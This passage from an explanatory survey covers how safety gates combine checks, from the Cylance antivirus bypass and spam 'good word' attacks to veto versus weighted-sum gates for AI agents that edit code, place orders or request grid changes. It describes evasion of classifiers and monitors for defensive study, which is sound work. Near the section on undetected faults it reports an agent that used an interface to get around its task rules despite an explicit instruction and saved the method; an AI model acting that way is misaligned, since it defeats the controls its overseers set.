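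The product also had a list of exceptions, a few dozen families of programs that it allowed or blocked regardless of the model's score. The game was on the list. Disguising malware as a listed program looked too hard, because the product compared programs using thousands of features. But the researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained its model to accept the game, which would have biased the model towards the game's text. They could not confirm how the bias arose.

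### Success rates and fixes

Published success rates for the bypass differ. Skylight tested 384 malicious files, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a lower rate for them than Skylight's report. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives two more figures in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

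| Who reported the figure | Malicious files that passed as safe | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | 88.54% | Its best result on 384 files |
| SecurityWeek | Over 83% | Skylight's claim for the same 384 files |
| CERT/CC | About 85% | A reported figure, not CERT/CC's own test |
| Cylance | 50% | Internal tests, cited by CERT/CC |

The first three figures probably all come from Skylight's work. Cylance's figure is hard to compare with them because CERT/CC doesn't describe the files the company tested. CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate.

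BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied on 21 July that this was not a "universal bypass", because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. But Skylight had run altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other component stopped them.

BlackBerry Cylance added controls to detect tampering with features, strengthened the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to try similar attacks. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the updated CylancePROTECT caught every variation. A day later, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, a separate product.

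CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the specific text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It saw the flaw as an example of a common weakness in machine learning and did not expect an easy solution. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside their models.

A signature match needs to block a file whatever its score, or added text could outweigh the match too. But signatures alone would not be enough. By Skylight's account, Cylance recognised a copy of Mimikatz with a single changed byte, which already put it ahead of more than half of its competitors.

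### Good words in spam

Spammers had been exploiting the same weakness for years. Many spam filters gave each word a positive weight if it was more common in spam and a negative weight if it was more common in legitimate mail, then blocked any message whose total weight exceeded a threshold. In a *naive Bayes* filter, adding the weights is equivalent to multiplying odds. If a message looks 100 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, adding three words that are each five times as common in legitimate mail divides those odds by 125, and the message then looks slightly more likely to be legitimate.

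Multiplying the odds was right for the three mechanics who inspected the same brakes, because they reported what they found. But a spammer adds words for their effect on the filter, so those words are not evidence of whether the message is honest.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how adding words to spam affected two filters trained with Hotmail messages. An attacker who compared ordinary English texts with known spam could find "good words" that got half of the blocked spam past either filter with 150 added words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them.

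The more accurate filter missed 31% less spam but relied more heavily on a few features. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the other filter. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests.

### Classifiers that ignore reassurance

Attackers can add almost anything to a file, but they can't easily remove the parts that do the harm. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018) that a malware author can make a program import functions it never uses, but removing one it does use may break it.

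A *monotonic* classifier uses this difference. Adding a feature to a file can raise the file's suspicion score but never lower it. In symbols, if every feature of file y is at least as large as the same feature of file x, then f(y) ≥ f(x). For a weighted sum, this means no feature can have a negative weight. A file with two suspicious features worth 3 points each scores at least 6, however much game text someone adds. The classifier can still add scores, so several mildly suspicious features can together block a file.

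This lowers accuracy because the classifier also ignores real evidence that a file is harmless. A backup program that reads every file on a disk may resemble malware, and a monotonic classifier can't clear it on the grounds that it comes from a trusted company. Keeping false refusals down then means letting more malware through. Incer and colleagues also had to drop features that attackers can easily change in either direction. Their classifier detected 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files, a drop in detection of about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier that used all the features.

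Microsoft began using monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus in late 2018. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models miss. Some malware carries a valid digital certificate that criminals obtained by impersonating a real business, although Incer and colleagues had considered trusted signatures hard for attackers to get. Designers therefore need to keep reviewing which features are hard to fake.

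Microsoft combines the models in a "stacked" ensemble, in which another model takes their scores as inputs. Unless that final model is also monotonic, a reassuring score from an ordinary model could still outweigh a monotonic model's warning.

The features must also be ones that added content can't lower. For example, the share of a file made up of a particular character falls when someone adds other text. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) trained a monotonic neural network on a standard set of features that included such proportions. It withstood attacks on only 71.5% of the malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

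They also proved that any detector able to withstand a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably transformed features. For instance, if an attacker can replace one function with an equivalent, the detector can count both together.

The loss in accuracy can be small. When Gimenez and colleagues kept only the features that a sample of attacks had never lowered, an ordinary random forest classifier withstood every attack they tried. Its accuracy at ranking malware above harmless files fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. But they tested eight kinds of attack, and a new kind might lower one of the remaining features.

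### Malware classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Many classifiers still have the weakness that Skylight found. In *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), adding 20 function imports typical of harmless software cut the share of malware that a detector caught from 87.5% to 30%, though the experiment used only 3,799 programs. Commercial products seem to do better. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that most of ten leading antivirus products resisted automatically altered malware, although a few were less resilient and some products outside the ten were highly vulnerable. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public dataset covering 3.2 million files, includes a test set of evasive malware, which its developers believe is the first of its kind.

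In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Simulated attackers who knew how each detector worked inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. The last column shows results for detectors retrained every month on newly labelled apps, including altered ones.

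| Detector | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that attackers could then hide | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum, monotonic | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Decision trees, monotonic | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| MalSets without its monotonic step | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

MalSets, the researchers' design, converts each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across all the lists, so adding features can't lower any of these values. This design alone stopped few attacks, because the final step could still treat some high values as signs of harmlessness. Once the researchers ruled out negative weights in that step, every attack failed.

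The monotonic step lowers MalSets' performance by about 10 points when nobody attacks and raises it by about 2 when they do. The gain rises to 8 points if attackers keep adding code until the detector rates the app harmless with high confidence. Whether the step is worthwhile therefore depends on how common and how determined such attackers are. The guarantee covers only added content, and the tests left out attackers who remove or disguise code.

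### Signals an attacker can write

Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, ask which evidence a gate should trust at all. They studied a tool that tests online services for weaknesses by attempting an attack and reading the response to decide whether it worked. Someone who controls part of the response can fake a success, and the tool then labels a nonexistent flaw "confirmed". This false approval produces a false report that analysts will treat as fact.

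An attacker can forge a check if they can write the data it reads and know the value that decides the result. A check that searches the response for telltale words meets both conditions. An outside attacker can't forge a check that looks for a secret number generated for that test, waits for a signal at the tester's own server, or separately reads back what the service has stored. By this standard, the text in a file should not be enough to clear it, because an attacker can write that text.

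Nine of the tool's 15 checks were forgeable. The researchers predicted the results for 16 other checks before attacking them. Their predictions were correct for 13, and for all 16 once they allowed the attacker one more ability. They also forged 10,325 of the 10,925 checks they could score in a public collection.

Fixed rules were easier to fool than AI models acting as judges. One rule failed when the attacker controlled 2% of the response, while the AI judges failed at a median of 50%. In one test, a sentence stating that the service returned no password made word-matching rules report a leak in 88% of cases. The judges were small open models, so these figures may not apply to leading models.

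The researchers compared several policies for deciding when the tool may confirm a finding. The next table shows the results of four of them on 39 findings that the tool had originally confirmed as genuine.

| What is enough to confirm a finding | False findings confirmed under attack | Genuine findings confirmed | Genuine findings confirmed or sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check | 97% | 100% | 100% |
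| One unforgeable check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One unforgeable check, or two forgeable checks that agree | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| The same, with other positive results sent to a person | 0% | 18% | 100% |

The stricter policies confirmed few genuine findings because most of those findings had set off only one check, which attackers could forge. Another design let either a fixed rule or a panel of AI judges confirm a finding. Attackers succeeded against it 99% of the time because they had to fool only one of the two.

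Fujiyama and Shamim favour the last policy in the table and argue that it takes up analysts' time only during an attack. But it also sends analysts 82% of the genuine findings. An attacker could waste their time, since the policy refers 97% of the attacked cases to them.

Requiring two forgeable checks to agree may also give less protection than the zeros suggest. In a separate test, a rule with three conditions failed in every case once the attacker wrote three parts of the response.

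All these results assume that the attacker does not run the service under test. A hostile operator receives both the secret number and the address of the tester's server, so it can forge those signals too. Such an operator could fool every public check.

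## AI agents that edit files and place orders

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so its output can change a file or spend money. Because a bad action may do damage before anyone reads what the agent wrote, developers put gates between the agent's decision and the tool that carries it out. Zabolotnii tested a gate on the kinds of file changes a coding agent might propose. Besanson tested one on simulated orders for a shop's stock. Both also worked out exactly when a sum of scores preserves each check's veto.

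### A permission rule for file changes

Zabolotnii's rule requires that every mandatory check return a 1 and that the agent's control policy has selected the action as the next step. The policy may leave out a check that doesn't apply, but it has to record why.

An agent's next step after a refusal depends on which check failed. In one example, an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The check for current information fails, so the agent has to fetch the list again. The order still needs a qualified clinician's approval, and if no clinician can respond in time, the agent has to wait or stop.

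Zabolotnii compared this rule with a weighted sum of risk signals, which refuses an action once the total reaches a threshold. He took the settings from an introductory example in the documentation of TypeSafe, a company that sells software for evaluating AI output. The example gives three risks the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's login details contributes 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, to the total. If the other two risks are absent, the system neither quarantines the message nor sends it for human review. Another page of the same documentation instead gives each hazard its own threshold.

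The test used 174 invented file changes, half faulty and half harmless. Some faulty changes reached forbidden folders through a disguised path or a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Others hid a password in encoded text or disabled the tests that would expose a bad change. The correct response was for the gate to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a human reviewer.

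Three detectors checked for forbidden locations, secrets and tampering with tests, and each returned yes or no. The vetoes and the sum both used these detectors. A simpler gate checked only the path the agent declared and the format of the change.

| Rule | Admitted, of 63 that needed blocking | Admitted, of 24 that needed review | Refused, of 87 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
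| Sum, TypeSafe's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Sum, best settings in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Declared path and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

With the example settings, no single detector could block anything, because the largest weight is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.6. The seven faults that the sum blocked all involved renamed test files, which set off two detectors and scored 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The simplest gate passed every symbolic link and every hidden secret, because it never followed the links or read the files.

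TypeSafe's numbers were an illustration for screening messages, so the 56 faults let through with those numbers are weak evidence about a scored gate tuned for code. When Zabolotnii searched for the best settings using the known correct answers, the scored gate made the same decision as the vetoes in all 174 cases. Both refused the same two harmless changes, which contained encoded text that the detector wrongly flagged as a secret.

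The zeros in the table overstate the gate's performance. In the first run, the vetoes and the best sum both admitted 7 of the 24 changes that needed review, because the detectors didn't recognise some ways of disabling tests. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and ran the same cases again. He had already rebuilt the collection of cases once, after finding that most of the 280 in an earlier version were near copies of each other.

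### When a sum of risks keeps every veto

Zabolotnii explains with a proof why the tuned sum matched the vetoes. Suppose each risk signal is 0 or 1, each weight is positive, and the weighted sum blocks an action once it reaches a positive threshold. The vetoes block an action if any signal is 1. The two rules agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight.

If every signal is 0, the total is 0, which is below the threshold, so both rules permit the action. If at least one signal is 1, the total is at least the smallest weight. So if the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight, the sum rule blocks the action whenever the veto rule does.

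Suppose the threshold is greater than one detector's weight. An action that sets off only that detector scores below the threshold, so it passes under the sum but is blocked under the vetoes. This half of the proof needs such an action to exist, and his collection contained at least one for each detector.

The smallest of the three weights is 0.25, so a threshold of 0.6 is far too high to match the vetoes. Zabolotnii tried the weights in all six orders with 19 thresholds each, for a total of 114 settings. The 30 settings that matched the vetoes on every case were those that used the five thresholds of 0.25 or lower.

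In those 30 settings, the weights have no effect on the decision, because any one signal is enough for a refusal. Vetoes written this way can also break when a developer adds a signal. If a fourth signal has a weight of 0.10 and the threshold stays at 0.25, the new signal can't cause a refusal alone. If the weights must add up to 1, the smallest of ten weights is at most 0.1, so the threshold has to fall as the number of checks grows. Separate vetoes don't need this adjustment. They also record which check failed, which a total alone doesn't show.

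### The same condition for safety scores

Besanson proves the mirror image of this result for safety scores, where a high number is good and the gate permits an action if the total reaches the threshold. Let each score run from 0 to 1 and let W be the sum of the weights. If one check returns 0, the other checks can contribute at most W minus that check's weight. This maximum is largest when the check with the smallest weight returns 0. A zero on any check therefore blocks the action exactly when:

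threshold > W − smallest weight

If the threshold is any lower, an action can score zero on the check with the smallest weight and still pass by scoring perfectly on the rest.

The two results state the same rule, one in terms of safety and the other in terms of risk. If each risk is 1 minus the safety score, the total risk is W minus the total safety score. Requiring a total safety score above W minus the smallest weight therefore means refusing once the total risk reaches the smallest weight. With TypeSafe's example weights, which add up to 1, the total safety score would have to exceed 0.75, but the example's risk threshold of 0.6 permits anything with a total above 0.4.

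An earlier draft by Besanson made the stronger claim that if a combined score rises whenever any check's score rises, and the gate permits at least one action, then the gate must also permit some action that a check has scored zero. A reviewer refuted this with the three-score example described earlier, in which a threshold of 2.5 gives every check a veto. Besanson then replaced the claim with the exact condition.

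*The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* (Lavi, 2026) claims that no choice of weights can guarantee that a failed requirement blocks an action, unless the designer turns the score into an explicit set of hard constraints. The proof assumes that the other scores can reach the threshold without the failed one, but a threshold of 2.5 rules that out. If a sum with such a high threshold already counts as a set of hard constraints, the claim is true by definition and a designer can't learn anything about weights from it.

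The United Nations Security Council's voting rule has the same structure. The council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten others. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) expresses the rule as a sum in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the others has 1, and a resolution needs 39 of the 45. Without one permanent member's votes, the total can reach only 38 and the resolution fails, but it can still reach 44 without the vote of one of the others. A single sum can therefore act as a hybrid rule, with vetoes for some checks and pooled scores for the rest.

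*A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes* (2013) gives the voting-theory names for the two roles. A "vetoer" is a member no group can win without, and a "passer" is a member who can win alone. Every check has to be a vetoer for permission when the gate adds up safety scores, and every signal has to be a passer for refusal when it adds up risks.

### Protection against zeros but not against doubts

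Both conditions concern checks that give the worst possible result. At a threshold of 2.5, a zero always blocks the action, but scores of 1, 1 and 0.5 add up to 2.5, so the action is allowed. If a score of 0.5 means even odds of harm, the action is allowed despite a serious doubt because the other two checks scored 1.

With a higher threshold, a smaller doubt is enough to block an action. If the threshold is 2.9, any score below 0.9 blocks the action. But three scores of 0.95 add up to only 2.85, so the gate also blocks an action that scored high on every check. Giving each check its own threshold of 0.9 would block the doubtful action and allow the good one. The soft-minimum score used for voice login also limits how much a high score can offset a low one.

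Risk signals between 0 and 1 cause the same difficulty. If the smallest weight and the threshold are both 0.25, a signal of 1 on the check with that weight is enough for refusal. A signal of 0.85 on the same check adds only 0.21, so the gate allows an action with an 85% chance of harm if the other signals are zero. Zabolotnii's proof covers only yes-or-no signals, and he doesn't predict how the rules compare when signals are continuous or noisy.

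Besanson came across the problem in his own system. Its checks can give five responses, which he scored as follows for the comparison with sums:

| Response | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Go ahead | 1 |
| Substitute | Replace bad data and go ahead | 0.75 |
| Degrade | Go ahead in a reduced form | 0.5 |
| Escalate | Hold for a person to decide | 0.25 |
| Block | Refuse | 0 |

"Escalate" should stop the action as "block" does, but it scores above zero. With equal weights and a threshold of 2.2, a block always stops the action, but two admits and an escalate total 2.25, so the action passes. When Besanson first tested his condition, it gave the wrong prediction in 25 of 800 random trials, all because a check had escalated the action. He then restricted the condition to blocks.

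He also went through all 125 combinations of responses from three checks. In 98 of them, at least one check returns "escalate" or "block". The worst of 264 settings for the weights and threshold permitted 48 of those 98. This is weaker evidence against sums than it sounds, because putting all the weight on one check, with a threshold of 0.5, is enough to produce the 48, and few designers would choose a gate that ignores two of its three checks.

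### Faults that no check detects

Zabolotnii designed both the gate and the 174 cases, so he also wanted cases from another source. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote 124 new ones from a description of the policy and the three checks. It worked in an empty folder, without the gate's code or the earlier cases. It labelled 79 of its cases faulty and 45 harmless.

The vetoes and the best sum admitted the same 35 of the 79 faulty changes, and the sum with TypeSafe's settings admitted 78. Zabolotnii then examined each of the 35.

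| What the admitted change did | Cases | Zabolotnii's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Created a symbolic link | 2 | Error in the test, which never created the link; the gate refuses the change once the link exists |
| Included a placeholder password or key | 11 | The detector ignores these on purpose |
| Weakened what a test checks | 6 | A job for another check, left out of this test |
| Used an unusual character to disguise a path | 1 | Missed |
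| Hid login details in an address, a setting or several lines | 7 | Missed |
| Switched off whole groups of tests | 8 | Missed |

The last three rows add up to 16 real misses. For the total, he removed the 11 placeholders and the 6 weakened tests from the 79 but kept the two links as faults the gate can stop. That leaves 16 misses out of 62, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

Leaving out the placeholders seems fair, since a made-up password exposes nothing. Excluding the weakened tests is harder to justify, because they got past the gate under test. Counting them as misses gives a miss rate of 22 of 68, or 32%. Both rates depend on what one AI model treated as a faulty change, and may not match what coding agents do in practice.

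No change to the combining rule would have caught these 16, because they set off none of the detectors. Zabolotnii had adjusted the detectors to catch everything in the first 174 cases, so those cases could no longer reveal this weakness. The new cases would also lose their value as a test if he used them to improve the gate.

Agents may also find ways to bypass the gate. Zabolotnii cites one agent whose developers reported that it found an interface that got around the rules of its task, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved the method for later. Checks on the official tools would not have covered the agent's use of that interface.

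### Approvals for an action that has since changed

Some checks can correct an action, whereas the gates described so far only permit or refuse it. Besanson studied how a correction by one check affects the others, using an online shop's sales records with invented errors in the data. An *evidence check* examines the data behind each order, an *authority check* compares the order's value with a spending limit, and a *resource check* compares its predicted cost and carbon emissions with a budget.

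If the evidence check finds a bad unit price, it can substitute the last trusted price, which changes the value of the order. In one simulated case with a spending limit of 35.54, the order was worth 31.06 at the wrong price and 40.02 at the corrected one. A gate that runs all the checks once, on the original order, approves 31.06 and then places an order for 40.02. The authority check's approval was correct for the original order but became out of date when the price changed.

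Conversely, if the wrong price is too high, the authority check may reject an order that would be within the limit at the correct price.

Besanson proposes making the correction, recalculating everything that depends on it, and then running every check again on the final order. If the order fails any check in this second round, the gate holds it. In the example, the second round compares 40.02 with the limit and sends the order to a person. *SARC* (2026), the earlier framework he builds on, already required fresh checks whenever a human operator changed an action.

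In one run of 10,164 orders, the single-round gate placed 239 that exceeded a limit. This number doesn't measure how common the problem is, because Besanson deliberately set the limits between the wrong and corrected values. With the second round of checks, no order broke a limit in any of 30 runs.

His proof that the remedy works assumes that the checks always give the same answer for the same input, that the corrected data passes the evidence check, that the corrections eventually stop, and that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the purchase. The last assumption will often fail in a busy company, where two agents may each see enough money in the same budget and both spend it.

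Human approvals can also become outdated. Zabolotnii ties each approval to the exact versions of the action, information and rules that the reviewer saw, and cancels it if any of them changes before the agent acts. His full model gave the intended result in all 18 test scenarios he wrote, compared with 13 for a version that accepted old approvals and 12 for one that used only the current check results. Since he also wrote the expected results, the scenarios confirm only that the model follows its specification.

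Zabolotnii also compared the model with a separately written program that had the same features. In all 72 simulated attempts to merge code into a protected project, both made the decision that two AI judges considered correct. Keeping track of versions therefore matters, but he found no advantage in his framework over another program that also tracks them.

### When two checks can both correct an order

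The resource check can also correct an order by reducing it to the largest quantity that fits the budget. The result may then depend on which correction comes first.

Suppose an agent orders 10 units at a recorded price of 5, the true price is 10, and the budget is 60. If the evidence check goes first, it raises the price to 10 and the order's value to 100. The resource check then cuts the order to 5 units, worth 50. (Money alone would allow 6 units, but the check also enforces a carbon limit, which is presumably why it stops at 5.)

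If the resource check runs first, it calculates a total of 50 for 10 units at a price of 5. That is within the budget of 60, so it leaves the quantity unchanged. The evidence check then corrects the price to 10, and the agent places an order totaling 100.

Besanson tried both sequences on a grid of 243 cases, made from three values each for the quantity, the wrong price, the right price, the cost budget and the carbon budget. The results differed in 86 of those cases, and in 150 of 200 cases with randomly chosen values. Both rates depend on the values he chose, but a single example is enough to prove that the sequence can matter.

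Running every check again at the end would catch the order for 100. But if the gate then held that order, the shop would get nothing, while the better sequence would have supplied 5 units within the budget. The final checks prevent unsafe orders, but avoiding unnecessary refusals also requires a good sequence. Besanson fixes the sequence in advance, with the evidence check first, and treats it as part of the organisation's policy. With three or more kinds of correction, one may undo another or make it necessary again, and he offers no general guarantee that the process will reach a stable result.

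Corrections can also spread errors that no check detects. In one run, Besanson's checks missed three of the eight kinds of data error he had inserted. Two of the three were plausible but wrong values. Because the evidence check accepted those values, it stored them as trusted data and later used some to "correct" other orders.

This happened about 15 times per run in the simulation of daily orders. When the system accepted a value only after three consecutive consistent readings, the average fell to 0.2. Using the median of the last three values reduced it to 1.8. Both methods make it less likely that one bad value will affect later orders, but neither detects the original error.

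### The cost of refusing and checking again

Zabolotnii and Besanson provide little evidence about the losses and delays that refusals cause. Zabolotnii's gate refused two harmless changes out of 87, but that result depends on the cases he chose, and he did not measure delays or reviewers' time in a working system. Besanson calculated the value of the orders his gate held. With ordinary limits, it held 572 of 10,164 orders because of bad data. Had the data been correct, those orders would have made up about 5% of the total value. With tight budgets, it held two-thirds of the orders. He did not estimate lost sales or how many of the held orders a person could have corrected and released.

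In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of different ways of re-checking. They used 16 database operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access, and changed the data between the agent's decision and its action. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. For example, an agent that plans to publish a validated dataset should stop if the validation later fails. It can go ahead if the only change is a new entry in the audit log.

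The paper compared three rules against having no check. The first refuses the action if anything in the system has changed, and the second refuses it if the record concerned has changed. The third tests again whether the conditions for the action still hold.

| Check just before the action | Unsafe actions, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Safely completed, share of all attempts |
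|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Has anything in the system changed? | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has this record changed? | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The third rule gave the same protection as the other two without their unnecessary refusals, and it added a median delay of 0.19 milliseconds. The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the reduction in refusals would be smaller in a system where most changes matter.

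The third rule also works only for conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as an approval that had expired or a file that another job had just started to use. The third rule missed all five. The rule that refuses after any change to the record caught the three that altered it. A crude test for change can therefore catch problems that nobody foresaw, but it also causes many needless refusals.

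Writing down the missing condition may not be enough either. For the file that another job had started to use, the researchers added a check for such use. The check worked if the other job had registered its use before the deletion began. If the registration and the deletion overlapped, the check read an older copy of the data, and the agent deleted the file every time. The problem disappeared only when both operations had to wait for the same lock.

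The gate also needs its own record of what the agent saw. In one design, the agent reported the version number of the record it had read, and the gate refused the action if the current number was different. The models sometimes reported the wrong number, which could match the current one by chance, and this let unsafe actions through in 4.9% of decisions. When the system kept the number itself, no unsafe actions got through.

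The information in a refusal message affects what an agent does next. In an experiment with small models, agents retried after 48% of refusals where retrying was never safe when the message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. That rate was 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and its current value. Larger models may respond differently.

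A database can check the conditions for a change and make the change in one step. An AI model that judges an action for a physical or constantly changing system takes time to answer, and the situation may change in the meantime. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies this delay in simulations of five self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and an object detector. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulation steps later, depending on the system.

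Their remedy estimates how long each approval will last. It divides the distance from the safety limit by the average size of recent changes:

steps an approval should last = distance from the limit ÷ average recent change per step

Suppose a network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 6%, and the rate has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval should last four steps. If the system updates every quarter of a second and the model takes two seconds to answer, the approval arrives eight steps late. It has expired by then, so the gate ignores it and uses a safe fallback.

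This reduced the share of approvals that had become wrong to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the improvement could come from accepting fewer approvals. Shraga and colleagues examined the effect on performance in the sensor network, where the share fell to zero and the system did as well on average as it had without the extra check. A sudden change can still make an approval wrong sooner than estimated, because the estimate uses the average recent change instead of the largest possible one.

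## An AI agent's requests on an electricity grid

Rechecking an action just before it happens doesn't help if the check relies on false data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied this problem on a simulated electricity network where an AI agent decides whether solar plants may export more power. In one experiment, two gates received the same four meter readings. The first gate blended the readings with its other data, while the second let any single reading block the request, so the results show the effect of the combining rule unusually clearly.

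### Solar power and the voltage limit

Solar plants raise the voltage on the local lines they feed. High voltage can damage equipment, so the network operator has to keep it within a range (95% to 105% of the nominal voltage in Xia's test). On a sunny day with little demand, the operator caps how much each plant may export. When a group of plants asks for higher caps, someone has to work out whether the voltage would stay within that range.

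The operator can't measure the voltage everywhere. A program called a *state estimator* calculates it from a few sensors on the network, forecasts of demand, and the reports that solar plants send over the internet. A *digital twin*, which is a software model built from the operator's records, then predicts how far the voltage would rise. The gate approves the request if, at every point on the network:

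estimated voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%

This is a conjunctive rule, because one point above the limit is enough for a refusal. Rafy (2026) built a similar gate, *TwinGridShield*, for AI agents that control a transmission network, but it checks the load on power lines instead of the voltage. In 500 simulated attacks, 421 of the proposed actions were unsafe, and the gate released none of them. But Rafy labeled the actions as safe or unsafe with the same model that the gate uses, so this result shows only that the program follows its own rule. When the real lines could carry 20% less than their limits in the twin, the gate accepted 30% of unsafe actions.

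An agent usually reads the same estimate and digital twin as the gate. If a false report hides a dangerous voltage, the agent proposes an unsafe action and the gate approves it. Their agreement adds no safety, just as a second sensor in a chemical plant adds little when one fault disables both.

The solar plants' reports are a plausible target. In 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three large makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. *To See the Wind and the Sun*, an October 2026 survey by the security company Modat, found at least 8,547 systems at European solar parks and wind farms that anyone can reach over the internet. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes a December 2025 attack that cut the links between more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and the grid operator. That attack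 shows that the channel is exposed, but it differs from the one Xia simulated because the attackers destroyed equipment and did not send false data.

### How false reports get past the ordinary gate

Xia added 26 solar plants to a standard test network with 123 connection points. One simulation stood in for the real grid, and neither the agent nor the gate could see it. The twin was a separate simulation, so it could be wrong. The 1,654 test cases were deliberately difficult. Safe requests would bring the highest voltage to between 104% and 104.95%, and unsafe ones to between 105.05% and 106.5%.

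The simulated attacker controls every solar plant's reports and knows how the operator's software works, but can't alter the operator's own sensors or the electricity meters. The attacker makes small changes to many reports at once, so that together they describe a plausible network with a lower voltage.

Operators screen for bad data by checking whether each reading fits with the others. This works poorly on local networks because they have few sensors, so the operator's estimate of a plant's output mostly follows the plant's own report. If a typical plant in Xia's test misstated its output by 100 kilowatts, the estimate would move by about 99, and the reading would differ from it by only about 1 kilowatt. In a typical attack, no plant's reported voltage changed by more than about half a percent.

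The ordinary gate would have refused 99% of these unsafe requests without the attack, but it approved 95% of them under attack. The next table compares that gate with several stricter ones. For each case and gate, Xia counted the most successful of three versions of the attack.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
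| Limit lowered to 104.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Limit lowered to 104% | 22% | 100% |
| Four new readings from the solar plants, each with a veto | 82% | 18% |
| Four electricity meters, which must agree with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Four electricity meters, each with a veto | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a trial of part of the request | 3.1% | 22% |

Lowering the limit works less well than getting better evidence. With the limit at 104%, the gate refused every safe request in the test. It still approved 22% of the unsafe ones, because an attacker who knows the margin can shift the estimate a little further. Asking the plants for new readings helped little, since the attacker could send the same false values again.

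The false refusals look worse here than they would in everyday use because every safe request was within one percentage point of the limit. The four-meter veto refused 56% of safe requests within a quarter of a point of the limit, but only 1% of those more than three-quarters of a point away. Xia suggests using the meters only for requests that the twin predicts will come close to the limit.

### What the meters check

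The gate in the last row first runs the ordinary check. If that approves the request, the gate reads four electricity meters, which report to the operator separately from the solar plants. At each meter it tests:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 105%

The gate refuses the request if any of the four checks fails. If all four pass, it allows a quarter or half of the extra power as a trial and compares the actual voltage rise with the predicted one. The trial is meant to catch mistakes in the operator's records. It does little to catch false reports, because they distort the starting voltage much more than the predicted rise.

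The gate that approved 58% of unsafe requests had the same meters but tested whether they agreed with the estimate. A meter can be wrong by 0.3%, so the gate has to tolerate differences of that size. An attacker can keep the false shift within that tolerance, and near the voltage limit a small shift is enough to get an unsafe request approved. A veto can therefore fail because its check tests the wrong thing. The better test ignores the estimate and checks whether the voltage at the meter has room to rise.

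The choice of meters also matters. The gate picks the points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise. When Xia instead picked the points with the highest estimated voltage after the change, the attacker could lower the estimate at the most dangerous point so that the gate didn't read the meter there. The four-meter veto then approved 15% of unsafe requests instead of 3.2%.

### The same readings, blended or given a veto

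The state estimator exists to combine measurements, so an engineer might argue that the four extra readings should go into it. Xia tested this with a blending gate, which added the readings to the estimator's other data, recalculated the voltages, and repeated the search for bad data with recalibrated thresholds. The veto gate used the same readings, with the same measurement errors, in the test described above.

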